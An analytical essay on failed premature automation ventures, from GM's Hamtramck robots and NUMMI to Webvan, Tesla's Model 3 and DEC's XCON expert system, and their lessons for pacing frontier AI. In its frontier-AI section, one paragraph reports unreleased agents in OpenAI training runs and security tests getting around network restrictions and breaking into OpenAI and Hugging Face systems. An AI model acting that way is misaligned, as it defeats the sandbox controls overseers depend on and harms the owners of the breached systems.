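# Failed Premature Automation Ventures and Their Lessons for Pacing Frontier AI

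## What premature automation is, and what pacing AI means

Premature automation means committing to automation at scale before the technology, the demand or the supporting systems can sustain it. Examples include building a factory full of robots, a chain of automated warehouses or a fleet of driverless cars, and dismissing staff in the belief that a program can do their work. Such ventures have failed repeatedly since the 1980s, and their history is now relevant to AI development, where company leaders have a similar worry about moving too early. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that AI models were improving too fast and that no company could slow down alone.

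Some ventures fail because they are too early, and others because the idea is wrong. Webvan, an American online grocer, built large automated warehouses at the end of the 1990s and went bankrupt in 2001. Fortune (2016), which ranked it among the biggest failures of the dot-com bubble, reported that too few people wanted groceries delivered to sustain the business, but that delivery start-ups multiplied once mobile connections had spread. Juicero, a San Francisco company, sold a machine costing several hundred dollars that pressed juice out of the company's own packs. Bloomberg reporters showed that a person could get nearly as much juice by squeezing the packs by hand, so more customers or better motors would not have given the machine a purpose. Juicero closed a few months later, in 2017.

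Even here the line is blurry, because "early" usually describes one part of a venture rather than the whole. Instacart, the biggest of the later grocery start-ups, has no warehouses of its own, and Modern Retail's *A cautionary tale* describes its approach as the exact opposite of Webvan's. Instacart's growth is good evidence that Webvan was early about home delivery, but much weaker evidence that it was early about automated warehouses, which may have been a mistake at any date.

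### Three kinds of "too early"

Sometimes the technology does not yet work reliably. It performs well in a demonstration but badly in everyday use, or it handles common situations but fails in rare ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading AI systems "jagged", because a system that excels at some difficult tasks may fail at others that look simpler. A manager who has watched a model write good code may therefore be wrong to conclude that it can handle customer complaints.

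A machine can also work well but have too few customers at its price. The definition should include price because demand can be large at one price and negligible at the price that covers the cost. For example, a household that would pay two dollars for delivery may refuse to pay ten.

The remaining shortfall is in the complements, the things a technology needs to be worthwhile, such as trained staff, clean data, redesigned work or rules. Kapoor and Adner (2016), in *Right Tech, Wrong Time*, use this shortfall to explain why some new technologies take over a market quickly while others need decades. Electric cars, for example, need a network of charging stations. The Tuck School of Business' *In with the New?*, an account of Adner's research, adds that the old technology can keep improving too. More efficient petrol engines reduce the advantage of the electric car, so a new product can become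 premature again without getting worse.

Complements inside a company are harder to see than charging stations. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper on when firms should adopt AI, lists the abilities a firm needs: choosing suitable tasks, preparing data, redesigning processes, checking outputs, training users, connecting the new system to the old ones and dealing with exceptions. A firm cannot get these by waiting for a better model. If a project fails because of the technology, waiting may be enough, since somebody else will probably improve it. But if it fails because of the firm's own organisation, the firm may be just as unprepared after waiting five years, even with better technology.

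Real failures combine the three shortfalls. An unreliable machine drives away customers, and untrained staff can make a reliable machine look broken. Saying that a venture failed for one of these reasons is therefore a judgement about which shortfall contributed most.

### Fixed costs, irreversible spending and pilots

A fixed cost is one a firm pays however much it produces, such as the price of a warehouse or a robot line. The break-even volume is the output at which the combined margin on all units covers the fixed cost. Automation generally raises both the fixed cost and the margin per unit, because the firm buys machinery and saves on wages.

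In an invented example, a grocer can run a warehouse by hand for a fixed cost of $2 million a year and keep $2 on every order, or automate it for $10 million a year and keep $5. The manual warehouse breaks even at one million orders and the automated one at two million. At 1.5 million orders, the manual warehouse earns $1 million and the automated one loses $2.5 million. At three million, the manual warehouse earns $4 million and the automated one earns $5 million. The same robots can be a good or bad purchase depending on sales, which the owner has to guess before ordering them.

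The guess would matter less if the owner could return the robots. But a firm can't recover much of the money it spends on automation. For example, a conveyor system that fits one grocer's building is worth little to anyone else. Tewari makes the same point about AI software, where the lasting expense is in integration, new controls and the redesign of work. When the technology improves quickly, a system built tightly around this year's model may also capture only a fraction of next year's progress unless the firm pays to redo much of the work. A firm therefore benefits from keeping an irreversible decision open until it knows more, and economists call this benefit the option value of waiting.

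A pilot is a limited trial that a firm runs to gain knowledge before a large commitment. It brings in little money, but the firm can abandon it and lose no more than the cost of the trial. Tewari distinguishes a pilot from a small version of the full rollout because a pilot's return is learning. "Start small" is therefore incomplete advice, since a pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs and are still useful at full scale. A trial in one well-run office, with the vendor's engineers on site, may teach a firm little about its other two hundred offices.

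The firm must also be free to stop. Drawing on earlier work by Adner and Daniel Levinthal, Tewari cautions that a series of steps counts as an option only if the downside is limited and a real decision remains. If the chief executive has already announced the national launch, the trial is only the first stage of that launch.

Tewari, an investor, offers a theoretical model but no data on how firms fared. The model also leaves out competitors, which is a considerable omission because firms usually skip the pilot to pre-empt a rival.

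### Frontier AI: developing a model and deploying it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, unlike a robot that welds one seam or a program that gives one kind of advice. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group from Chinese universities and institutes, defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power. Its definition is broader because it also includes leading models in specialised fields, and the agents and robots that run on such models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with little human direction.) Under either definition, a model can be at the frontier in spring and ordinary by winter, which makes it difficult to write laws about frontier AI.

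Deployment is putting a system into use, as distinct from developing it. Bengio and colleagues' glossary lists it as a late stage, after data collection, pre-training (the first and most computation-intensive stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from vast amounts of data) and post-training, which refines the model.

With most machines, this distinction matters little to outsiders. A robot that misbehaves in the manufacturer's workshop is the manufacturer's problem. Frontier AI is different, partly because its developers are also its first users. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, observe that the staff of AI companies seem to work with the strongest models for weeks or even months before customers can. One use is research on the next model.

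Harm can also begin before release. Between May and July 2026, unreleased agents in OpenAI's internal training runs and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who discuss the incident, note that release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. They want oversight to cover the earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

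### What pacing means

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development or deployment of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up, though people use the word differently. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention can catch up, and insists that this "does not mean halting model training". Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing more exactly as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability come into existence within a jurisdiction. That definition includes a temporary halt, which the group lists as its first and simplest option. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, identifies two promises in such proposals, a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on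 how late any advance may arrive. Fist and Khan find the word vague, with some justification.

Most of the 2026 proposals concern development rather than deployment. In July, employees of the leading companies asked the US government for help in building tools to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Some proposals would even speed up deployment. The AI Futures Project, for example, would have companies reserve a large share of their computing power for serving customers, which leaves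 less for building the next model. The main exceptions are three bills before the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require official approval before a release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

The historical failures, by contrast, are failures of deployment. General Motors and Webvan put machines to work before the conditions were right, and the loss fell mainly on their own investors and employees. Outsiders were sometimes harmed too, as when a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, badly injured a pedestrian. With frontier AI, the main concern is the hazard externality, the danger that one developer's speed creates for other people. A company has much less reason to slow down when rushing mostly endangers strangers than when it loses the company's own money.

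The case for pacing AI can nonetheless be described in similar terms, with safety methods as the complement that lags behind. The worry is the reverse of Webvan's, because the product works and sells while the safety methods that should accompany it are missing. Rules can also be premature. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work and governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow AI sharply now, but all favour an immediate pilot of moderate pacing.

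### Five famous failures, and how they can mislead

The historical evidence comes from five cases: General Motors' robot factories of the 1980s and the American robot makers that hoped to supply them; the companies that sold expert systems in the same decade, which were programs that applied if-then rules taken from human specialists to make a specialist's decisions; Webvan; Cruise; and several recent firms that replaced staff with AI and then hired people again. All had ample money and committed early, and there is a good public record of what happened to them. Because the cases come from very different settings, anything they share is unlikely to be a quirk of one industry.

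But they are all well-known failures, which makes them a poor sample because it leaves out the companies that rushed and survived. Fortune (2015) describes how Amazon, which began with books, quickly expanded to sell everything and wiped out specialists such as eToys. Amazon also built warehouses very quickly and lost a lot of money in those years, yet it is rarely cited as a warning against haste.

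Suppose that a hundred firms rush and a hundred go slowly, and that forty fail in each group. A historian who studies only the forty that rushed and failed will find haste in every case and may well blame it, although it made no difference. The historian will also miss the cautious firms that failed because they waited too long. To learn how often early expansion fails, researchers need samples that include the successes.

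Case studies can correct a little of this by comparing a failed company with a similar one. Peapod, an online grocer of Webvan's time, survived the crash by growing slowly, according to Modern Retail. But it also had the backing of Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch supermarket group, which paid $73.5 million for a majority stake in 2000, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of slow growth.

Hindsight makes the causes of a failure look obvious. Some 36 million people in the world had access to the internet in 1996, according to *Grocery Delivery*, a student analysis from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. That was a small base for a mass-market online grocer, but it was more than doubling every year. A planner could reasonably have projected that growth forward, and would have been roughly right about the internet but wrong about groceries.

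Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviews of AI decisions judge the decision rather than its outcome, since reasonable decisions can turn out badly and reckless ones well. Reviewers would ask whether the people in charge disclosed the evidence, stated how uncertain it was, answered warnings in writing, and left critics alone. The rule suits old business failures just as well, but it is hard to apply to companies whose internal papers are lost or private, because often only the outcome is on record.

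Calling a venture "early" is a judgment made in hindsight. Webvan counts as early because others later succeeded at delivering groceries, but in 2001 an observer could fairly have called the whole idea wrong. People making decisions about frontier AI in 2026 don't know how it will turn out, but they can examine in advance whether the technology works outside demonstrations, whether demand covers the fixed cost, and whether the complements exist.

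Three questions apply to the five cases. The first is whether the problem was the technology, the demand or the complements. The second is what followed for later investment, safety practice and public trust. The third is how much of this carries over to pacing frontier AI, where the decision is usually whether to build a model at all, and where a mistake may harm people with no stake in the company.

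## General Motors' robot factories and the American robot makers

General Motors (GM) was the largest car maker in the world when Roger Smith became its chairman in 1981, but Japanese companies were winning its customers with small, reliable and cheaper cars. In 1979 a small Japanese car cost about $1,500 less to make than a similar American one, according to press reports collected by a University of Texas project on GM's automation. Many American executives attributed the difference to wages, and Smith saw automation as the remedy. He warned the car workers' union that whenever it asked for another dollar, "a thousand more robots start looking more practical", according to the Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*.

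The diagnosis was doubtful. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) puts direct labour at only 10 percent of GM's total costs and purchased parts at 70 percent. Those shares come from a later period, and labour's share was probably higher in the 1980s, when GM made most of its parts itself. But if a car cost, for illustration, $6,000 to build, removing every assembly worker would have saved $600 at a labour share of 10 percent and $1,200 at 20 percent. Neither saving would have closed a gap of $1,500, even if the robots had been free.

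### Hamtramck and Saginaw

GM's plant at Lordstown, Ohio, already had 26 welding robots in 1970 and was more automated than any earlier car factory, according to Quartz's *GM's decline truly began with its quest to turn people into machines*. Smith's plans were far larger. Assembly Magazine reports that GM owned 302 robots in 1980 and aimed to have 14,000 by the end of the decade.

The showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985 to build Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles. To make room for it, the city of Detroit bought about 1,500 homes, businesses and churches in a neighbourhood called Poletown and moved 3,400 people, many of whom fought the plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985) reported that the plant would eventually employ 4,500 workers and 260 robots and turn out 60 cars an hour. According to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*, the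 plant cost GM $500 million and had 50 automated guided vehicles, small driverless trucks that follow cables under the floor and bring parts to the robots and workers. Cameras and laser gauges checked the work.

GM built a much smaller "factory of the future," called Vanguard, in Saginaw, Michigan, to test its newest equipment. It had $52 million of machinery and only 42 workers over two shifts, or about $1.2 million of equipment per worker. Vanguard was the nearest thing GM had to a pilot, but the press was describing the test plant in 1988, three years after Hamtramck had opened. GM had already made the large commitment before it could learn much from the small one.

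### What broke, and why the repairs took so long

Hamtramck's problems began at once. Maryann Keller, a car industry analyst, saw robots spraying paint on each other instead of on the cars, the line standing still for hours while technicians searched for software faults, and computers sending wrong instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars (IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* summarises her account). Other robots fitted Buick bumpers to Cadillacs because they could not tell the models apart. Guided vehicles went off course, and GM had to send cars to an old Cadillac plant for repainting. A year after opening, Hamtramck was still running at half capacity.

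An automated line is much less reliable than the machines in it. Suppose that each of 260 robots works 99.9 percent of the time, that their faults are independent, and that any stopped robot stops the line. The line then runs about 77 percent of the time. If each robot works 99 percent of the time, the line runs only about 7 percent of the time. Real factories lose less time than this, because they keep stocks of half-finished cars between stages and a worker can sometimes take over from a robot. But the calculation shows why a robot that performs well in a demonstration can still keep a factory from running well, and why engineers at Hamtramck had to fix a great many small faults before output rose.

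Those faults were also hard to find. The monitoring computers produced more data than the workers had time to read, so the necessary adjustments came late, according to the University of Texas account. GM also wanted machines from different manufacturers to exchange data through a common standard, the Manufacturing Automation Protocol, but work on the standard went much more slowly than planned.

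The people who solved a problem often did not stay to pass on the solution. *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) compares traditional mass production with the Toyota style, or lean production, which keeps small stocks of parts and gives workers the training and authority to solve problems themselves. In a mass-production plant, outside vendors or staff specialists usually install and debug new equipment, then take what they learned to the next job. Lean plants often give that work to the people who will run the machine.

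By late 1986 GM was scaling back its automation plans. Smith admitted that "the software has been a problem", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*. Two of GM's newest assembly plants, both full of robots, employed more people and were less productive than many of its American competitors' older factories. GM had also planned to build its next family cars, code-named GM10, without a conventional assembly line. Guided vehicles would have carried each body between independent work stations, so a faulty car could wait for repair without holding up the others. The project fell behind schedule, and managers went back to the conventional line.

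GM also cut the planned output of Saturn, a new subsidiary that was supposed to beat the Japanese at small cars, from 500,000 cars a year to a starting rate of 200,000. Saturn's president, Richard LeFauve, had come to prefer a schedule slow enough for the company to solve each problem as it arose.

### What the money bought

Published totals for GM's spending run from $42 billion to $90 billion, and all of them cover more than robots, though writers often present them as the price of the robots. The $42 billion in the University of Texas account covers 1980 to 1987 and paid for re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones. Helper and Henderson's figure of more than $45 billion for 1980 to 1985 combines automation with acquisitions, such as companies bought for their technology. The Tuck School of Business case presents roughly the same sum as the cost of the automation strategy,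 but it also quotes GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, who in 1986 described the $45 billion as what GM had spent "on the automotive business" since 1980, a far wider category.

The $90 billion figure comes from Lean Blog (2016), a management consultant's site, and covers ten years. In 1986 GM planned to spend another $34.7 billion by the end of 1989, which, added to the earlier $45 billion, gives about $80 billion for the decade. So $90 billion is believable as a rough total for all GM's investment, including new models and ordinary factory repairs, but it is far too high for robots alone. All 14,000 robots GM wanted would have cost $2.8 billion, even at a generous $200,000 each with installation.

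GM could have stopped its automation programme, because it spent the money in thousands of separate payments over many years. It spent $6 billion on new technology and automation in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985. Internal studies in 1985 found that four years of heavy spending had not changed the Japanese cost advantage. F. Alan Smith calculated that GM could have bought Toyota and Nissan outright with the next $34.7 billion. In principle GM could reconsider every year, but the board kept approving the plans, and one retired director recalled that "unanimity on this board is assumed".

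### NUMMI: the same workers, fewer robots

GM's own operations offered a better comparison than the stock market. In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened a closed GM factory at Fremont, California, as a joint venture called New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). Toyota ran the plant and designed the cars, most of which GM sold. About 85 percent of the workers had been at the old factory, which was among GM's least productive and where a quarter of the staff might be absent on a given day. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports that absence fell to around 3 percent under Toyota's managers.

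NUMMI had 170 robots, though people sometimes describe it as a factory without any. Mark Hogan, GM's senior manager there, estimated that it was 10 to 20 percent less automated than a typical GM plant making cars of that size. The bigger difference was the pace of automation. Hogan described Toyota's method as "perfecting small automated cells and expanding them only gradually". Toyota also raised output gradually. The first car came off the line in December 1984, and the first shift did not reach full production until October 1985.

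John Krafcik, a former quality engineer at NUMMI, compared it with GM's plant at Framingham, Massachusetts, and with Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan, on which NUMMI was modelled. Womack, Jones and Roos (1990), in *The Machine That Changed the World*, published figures adjusted for differences in the cars and in the work each plant did itself. The defect figures include only assembly defects that buyers found.

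| | GM Framingham | NUMMI | Toyota Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per car, unadjusted | 40.7 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Hours of work per car, adjusted | 31 | 19 | 16 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | 130–135 | 45 | 45 |
| Stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 days | 2 hours |

The old Fremont factory needed about 43 unadjusted hours of labour per car in 1978, and Toyota later halved that in the same building with largely the same people.

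The table exaggerates how far behind GM was overall. Womack, Jones and Roos later found that Framingham was the worst American-owned plant in their survey. The design of the car also mattered. When GM compared its plant at Fairfax, Kansas, with a Ford plant near Atlanta, it attributed 41 percent of the productivity gap to Ford's car being easier to assemble. The Ford's front bumper, for example, had ten parts, while the GM car's had a hundred. GM's plant was the more automated of the two, but GM found that automation explained none of the gap.

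Good management did not guarantee a profit either. Sales of NUMMI's first car, the Chevrolet Nova, were disappointing, the plant ran at under 60 percent of capacity in 1988, and it had still not reached its break-even point in 1991. The same shortage of customers can ruin an automated factory, but NUMMI had spent less on machines and its workers could do several jobs, so it could use the slack time for training and for work it usually paid contractors to do.

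### Why GM could not copy Toyota

GM had the right to study all this and sent managers to do so. One vice-president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same. Some GM staff understood the problem better. Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026) describes an internal GM study that attributed NUMMI's results to its managers' beliefs about people rather than to its tools. Yet Helper and Henderson date GM's general adoption of Toyota's practices to the first decade of the 2000s, about twenty years later.

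Their explanation rests on what economists call relational contracts. These are understandings that can't be fully written down in advance or proved in court afterwards, so people keep them only because they value the future relationship. The cord above each work station at Toyota is a clear example. A worker who sees a fault pulls it to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. Stopping the line can cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit on a popular model, and no rulebook can list every fault that justifies it. Managers have to trust the worker's judgement, and the worker has to trust that pulling the cord won't bring punishment. When GM installed cords in some of its other factories, supervisors yelled at workers who pulled them.

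Helper and Henderson divide the difficulty into problems of credibility and clarity. GM lacked credibility because it had treated workers and suppliers as opponents for decades. In 1984 it proposed teams and joint problem-solving to the union, but a leaked memo then suggested that it meant to use the new contract to cut jobs. Both sides also lacked clarity because they had to learn what cooperation required in hundreds of new situations. Helper saw the result in 1990 at a GM parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey. Workers had filled in quality charts and sent many suggestions, but management had assigned no one to read them, and the workers soon gave up.

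Toyota earned credibility by laying nobody off when NUMMI was short of orders in 1987 and 1988. The plant put surplus workers into classes or into teams designing the production of the next model. GM faced a similar test in 1991, after losing nearly $5 billion on its North American operations, and announced that it would close 21 plants and cut 74,000 jobs.

This account is persuasive about why imitation was slow, though Helper and Henderson admit that they cannot separate credibility from clarity in hindsight. It also slightly oversimplifies, since parts of GM did learn. The Christian Science Monitor's *Buick Sets Pace for General Motors* reported that GM's Buick City complex in Michigan adopted NUMMI's problem-solving method and within two and a half years cut the time to assemble a car by 23 percent, to 36 hours. Buick City was still well behind the Japanese.

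### Was it haste or management?

If management was the problem, "premature" may be the wrong description of GM's robots, because better machines in 1990 would have had the same supervisors. Womack, Jones and Roos take this view. They observed that badly organised high-tech plants add about as many technicians and service workers as they remove from the line, and concluded that a lean organisation must come before advanced automation.

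MacDuffie and Krafcik tested the idea on about sixty assembly plants worldwide. They grouped the plants by level of automation and by whether they followed mass or lean production, then averaged hours per car and defects per 100 cars in each group.

| | Mass production | Lean production |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 41 hours, 104 defects | 35 hours, 73 defects |
| More automated | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

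Highly automated mass-production plants needed 36 percent more hours than equally automated lean ones and had 61 percent more defects. On average, automation was associated with savings of 11 hours per car in mass-production plants and 13 in lean ones, and with about 25 fewer defects in both. These averages suggest that robots helped badly run factories nearly as much as well-run ones. MacDuffie and Krafcik's stronger conclusion, that lean production is necessary for using high levels of automation effectively, rests on other results, mainly that the step from moderate to high automation seemed to help only in lean plants. Very few plants were both lean and lightly automated, and a survey taken at one date reveals little about a factory's chaotic first year.

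Haste is the better explanation for that first year. Lean Blog, citing the book *Comeback*, reports that a Toyota adviser, Susumu Uchikawa, warned GM that it was overloading Hamtramck with untested automation and a new workforce at the same time. *Ford's Approach*, from the University of Texas, likewise argues that GM gave its managers and workers too little time to master the machines, while Ford automated more carefully.

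Hamtramck's later history supports both sides. Its manager, Larry Tibbitts, recalled that output improved when the plant removed its "unproved and misapplied technology", though he gave more credit to involving the employees. Between 1986 and 1991 defects per car fell by 73 percent. Robots then returned in much larger numbers, and Automotive Design & Production later counted more than 1,100 on the same floor, there to help the operators. Guided vehicles, which had once gone astray, became commonplace. So the idea of a heavily robotic Hamtramck was sound, but GM had tried to build it when neither the machines nor the staff were ready.

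Management therefore explains why GM lagged behind Toyota for so long, in old plants as well as new, while haste explains the disorder at Hamtramck and how much GM spent. A more patient GM would probably still have trailed Toyota for years, but it would have lost less money.

### The robot makers' boom and bust

The robot makers had waited a long time for a customer like Smith. George Devol, an American inventor, applied for a patent on a programmable arm in 1954, and Joseph Engelberger, an engineer and businessman, built a company, Unimation, around it. In 1961 its first machine started work at a GM plant near Trenton, lifting hot metal castings out of a press. This was probably the plant that Helper visited three decades later. The arm worked, but few American firms wanted it at its price. Engelberger found more interest in Japan, where Kawasaki licensed the technology in 1968. Unimation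 didn't make a profit until 1975, and it survived until then because larger companies with a stake in it covered its losses.

Around 1980, General Electric, Westinghouse, IBM and Bendix entered the robot business, along with many start-ups. Westinghouse paid $107 million for Unimation. In 1982 GM formed a robot company, GMFanuc, in equal partnership with Fanuc, a Japanese firm best known for the electronic controls of machine tools. This hurt Unimation because GM, its most important American customer, now owned half of a rival and was turning to electric robots, while Unimation's heavy machines were hydraulic.

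The newcomers had very few buyers. Car makers bought about half of all robots sold in the United States, and GM was the largest buyer among them. Its target of 14,000 robots was several times the number in use in the country in 1980. A supplier that hired engineers and built capacity for that target depended on Smith's plans to break even. When GM postponed and cancelled projects in 1986, orders for robots fell sharply, and no other industry was ready to replace them.

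Most of the large American firms then left the robot business. General Electric stopped making robots. Westinghouse sold Unimation to Stäubli, a Swiss maker of textile machinery, before the end of the decade. In 1990 Cincinnati Milacron, an Ohio machine-tool company, sold its robot business to the Swiss-Swedish group ABB. Adept Technology, which former Unimation engineers had founded in 1983, survived as an independent American company, though it was much smaller than those firms.

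Fanuc stayed, and in 1992 it bought out GM's half of the joint venture. Its machine-tool controls brought in money even when robots weren't selling, so it could survive a few bad years. It also had steadier customers at home, where Japanese car makers were buying robots heavily. The least automated plant that Womack, Jones and Roos surveyed in Japan did 34 percent of its assembly steps by machine, against an average of about 24 percent in MacDuffie and Krafcik's worldwide sample. That plant was also the most efficient in the world. The firms that organised their factories well went on to buy the machines, and Fanuc was still in business to sell them. GM has since renamed its Hamtramck plant Factory Zero and installed about 50 Fanuc arms there while 1,300 workers remain laid off, according to a report reposted in Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300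 Workers*.

### Tesla's Model 3

NUMMI closed in 2010, and the electric-car company Tesla bought the building. In July 2017 Tesla began making the Model 3 there, its first car for the mass market, and planned to reach 5,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wanted a factory so automated that it would look alien. In the last three months of 2017 Tesla made 2,425 Model 3s in total.

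Much of the trouble came from automating work that other car makers had left to people. Welding suits robots because steel panels are rigid and always arrive in the same shape. Final assembly involves wires, hoses, seals and trim, which bend and slip, and Womack, Jones and Roos wrote in 1990 that even the best factories did this work largely by hand. Tesla tried to automate much of it, and also built an elaborate conveyor network to carry parts to the line. The network did not work, and Tesla tore it out.

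In April 2018 Musk wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". Unlike GM, Tesla had hundreds of thousands of customers already waiting for the car, so weak demand did not cause its shortfall. Tesla also changed course within months, while GM had taken years. It replaced some of the robots with workers and put up an extra assembly line under a large tent beside the factory. It first made 5,000 Model 3s in a week at the end of June 2018, six months late.

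## The expert-system companies of the 1980s

While General Motors was installing robots, other companies were trying to automate the judgement of specialists with expert systems. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts commercial investment in the technology at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. IBM, General Electric and GM itself built systems for their own use, and several new companies sold tools for building them. Many of the programs did what their owners wanted, but within a few years most of the companies that had pioneered the tools were in trouble.

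### How an expert system works

An expert system stores its knowledge separately from the inference engine, the general program that reasons with it. The knowledge is a list of rules, each with conditions and an action. The engine compares the rules with the facts of a case, picks a rule whose conditions are all true, and carries out its action. The action changes the facts, so the engine repeats the process until no rule applies.

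Suppose a computer maker checks its orders with three rules (the example is invented):

1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and the main cabinet is full, add a second cabinet and put the controller there.
3. If the order has a second cabinet but no cable to the first, add a cable.

A customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose cabinet is already full. At first only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. The controller has no slot, so rule 2 now applies and the engine adds a second cabinet. Rule 3 then applies, and the engine adds a cable. The order for a disk drive has led to a cable, although no single rule connects the two. Programmers call this process forward chaining because it runs from the facts to a conclusion. Other systems, such as Stanford University's medical program MYCIN, chained backwards,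 from a possible diagnosis to the facts that would support it.

Because the engine is general, a company could in principle sell the same one to a hospital and a computer maker and let each customer write its own rules. The industry's business plans depended on this idea.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

The industry's showcase was a program at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large American computer maker. DEC let customers choose their own components, so most orders were one of a kind. A typical machine in its VAX line had about 90 components, and employees had to check that nothing was missing and work out where everything went. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs. In December 1978 it took the problem to John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, who wrote a program called R1. DEC later renamed it XCON.

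In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes a first version of the program that had about 250 rules, took three months to build, and could handle simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, because the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. Six specialists then checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to correct. DEC put the program to work in January 1980.

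The trial was a poor guide to XCON's later performance because its fifty orders covered only a tiny fraction of the combinations that customers could order. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. Roughly a fifth of those reports were mistaken, so about one order in three had a real problem.

DEC kept going, though it almost cancelled the project three times. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that by 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97 percent of VAX-11 orders, and more accurately than people had. Estimates of the yearly saving range from $25 million, in Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, to about $40 million, which the University of Auckland attributes to DEC. These savings are hard to check because they come from avoided mistakes.

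XCON's maintenance cost is better documented. At a meeting where the industry's pioneers discussed why it had declined, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum put the cost at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars (transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI*, 2018). Even a fifth of the lower savings estimate would have covered that.

But upkeep is largely a fixed cost, and DEC could spread it over many orders. XCON had processed 80,000 by 1986. A company with the same upkeep and a thousand orders a year would have paid $2,700 an order. DEC was also an unusually good place to try the idea because it had supplied computers to university AI laboratories throughout the 1970s, and many of its engineers already knew the field. McDermott also thought they had been lucky in their choice of computer. He and DEC nearly started with the PDP-11, an older line with more than ten times as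 many components, and he thought the project would probably have failed if they had.

### Why the upkeep kept growing

XCON never reached a final size. *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a DEC employee, gives its rule count for about 1984, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the last count.

| Date | Rules in XCON | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
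| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The final jump is too steep for a single year, so the 3,500 figure was probably out of date when it appeared. Soloway and colleagues report that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, which is roughly 12 every working day.

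Bobrow and colleagues attribute about 35 percent of the 2,500 rules that DEC added after the first version to new types of computer. Another 15 percent extended XCON to new tasks, such as the layout of cables, and the remaining half refined what it already did. Some refinements were needed because the designers had misunderstood what users needed. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and McDermott had designed XCON to add the missing parts. The factories didn't want this, because they assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest. Satisfying them took about 50 more rules.

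Specialists also could not list everything they knew in advance. They noticed a gap only when the program made a mistake, so developers had to add rules as errors appeared. When DEC's specialists swore that they had explained everything relevant to two parts of the task, McDermott wrote those parts as ordinary fixed procedures. The specialists were wrong, and he had to replace the procedures with rules.

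Each change also became harder to make. Suppose the computer maker in the earlier example releases a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 would add a second, useless controller, so a programmer rewrites it to exclude the new drive. But years earlier, a colleague may have written a rule that adds a disk manual to any order with a separate controller. Orders for the new drive now go out without a manual, although nobody has changed the manual rule. To change one rule safely, a programmer has to find all the others that depend on its results.

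The number of possible connections between rules grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of 750 rules contains about 281,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. Most of XCON's pairs could never affect each other, because McDermott had grouped the rules by stage of the job, but programmers still had to know which ones could. A rule set also becomes repetitive and muddled when people add rules one at a time. When McDermott's team rewrote XCON in 1980, it eliminated about 150 rules by removing repetition and simplifying. By 1987 DEC was rewriting the program again, in a new language designed to make changes easier.

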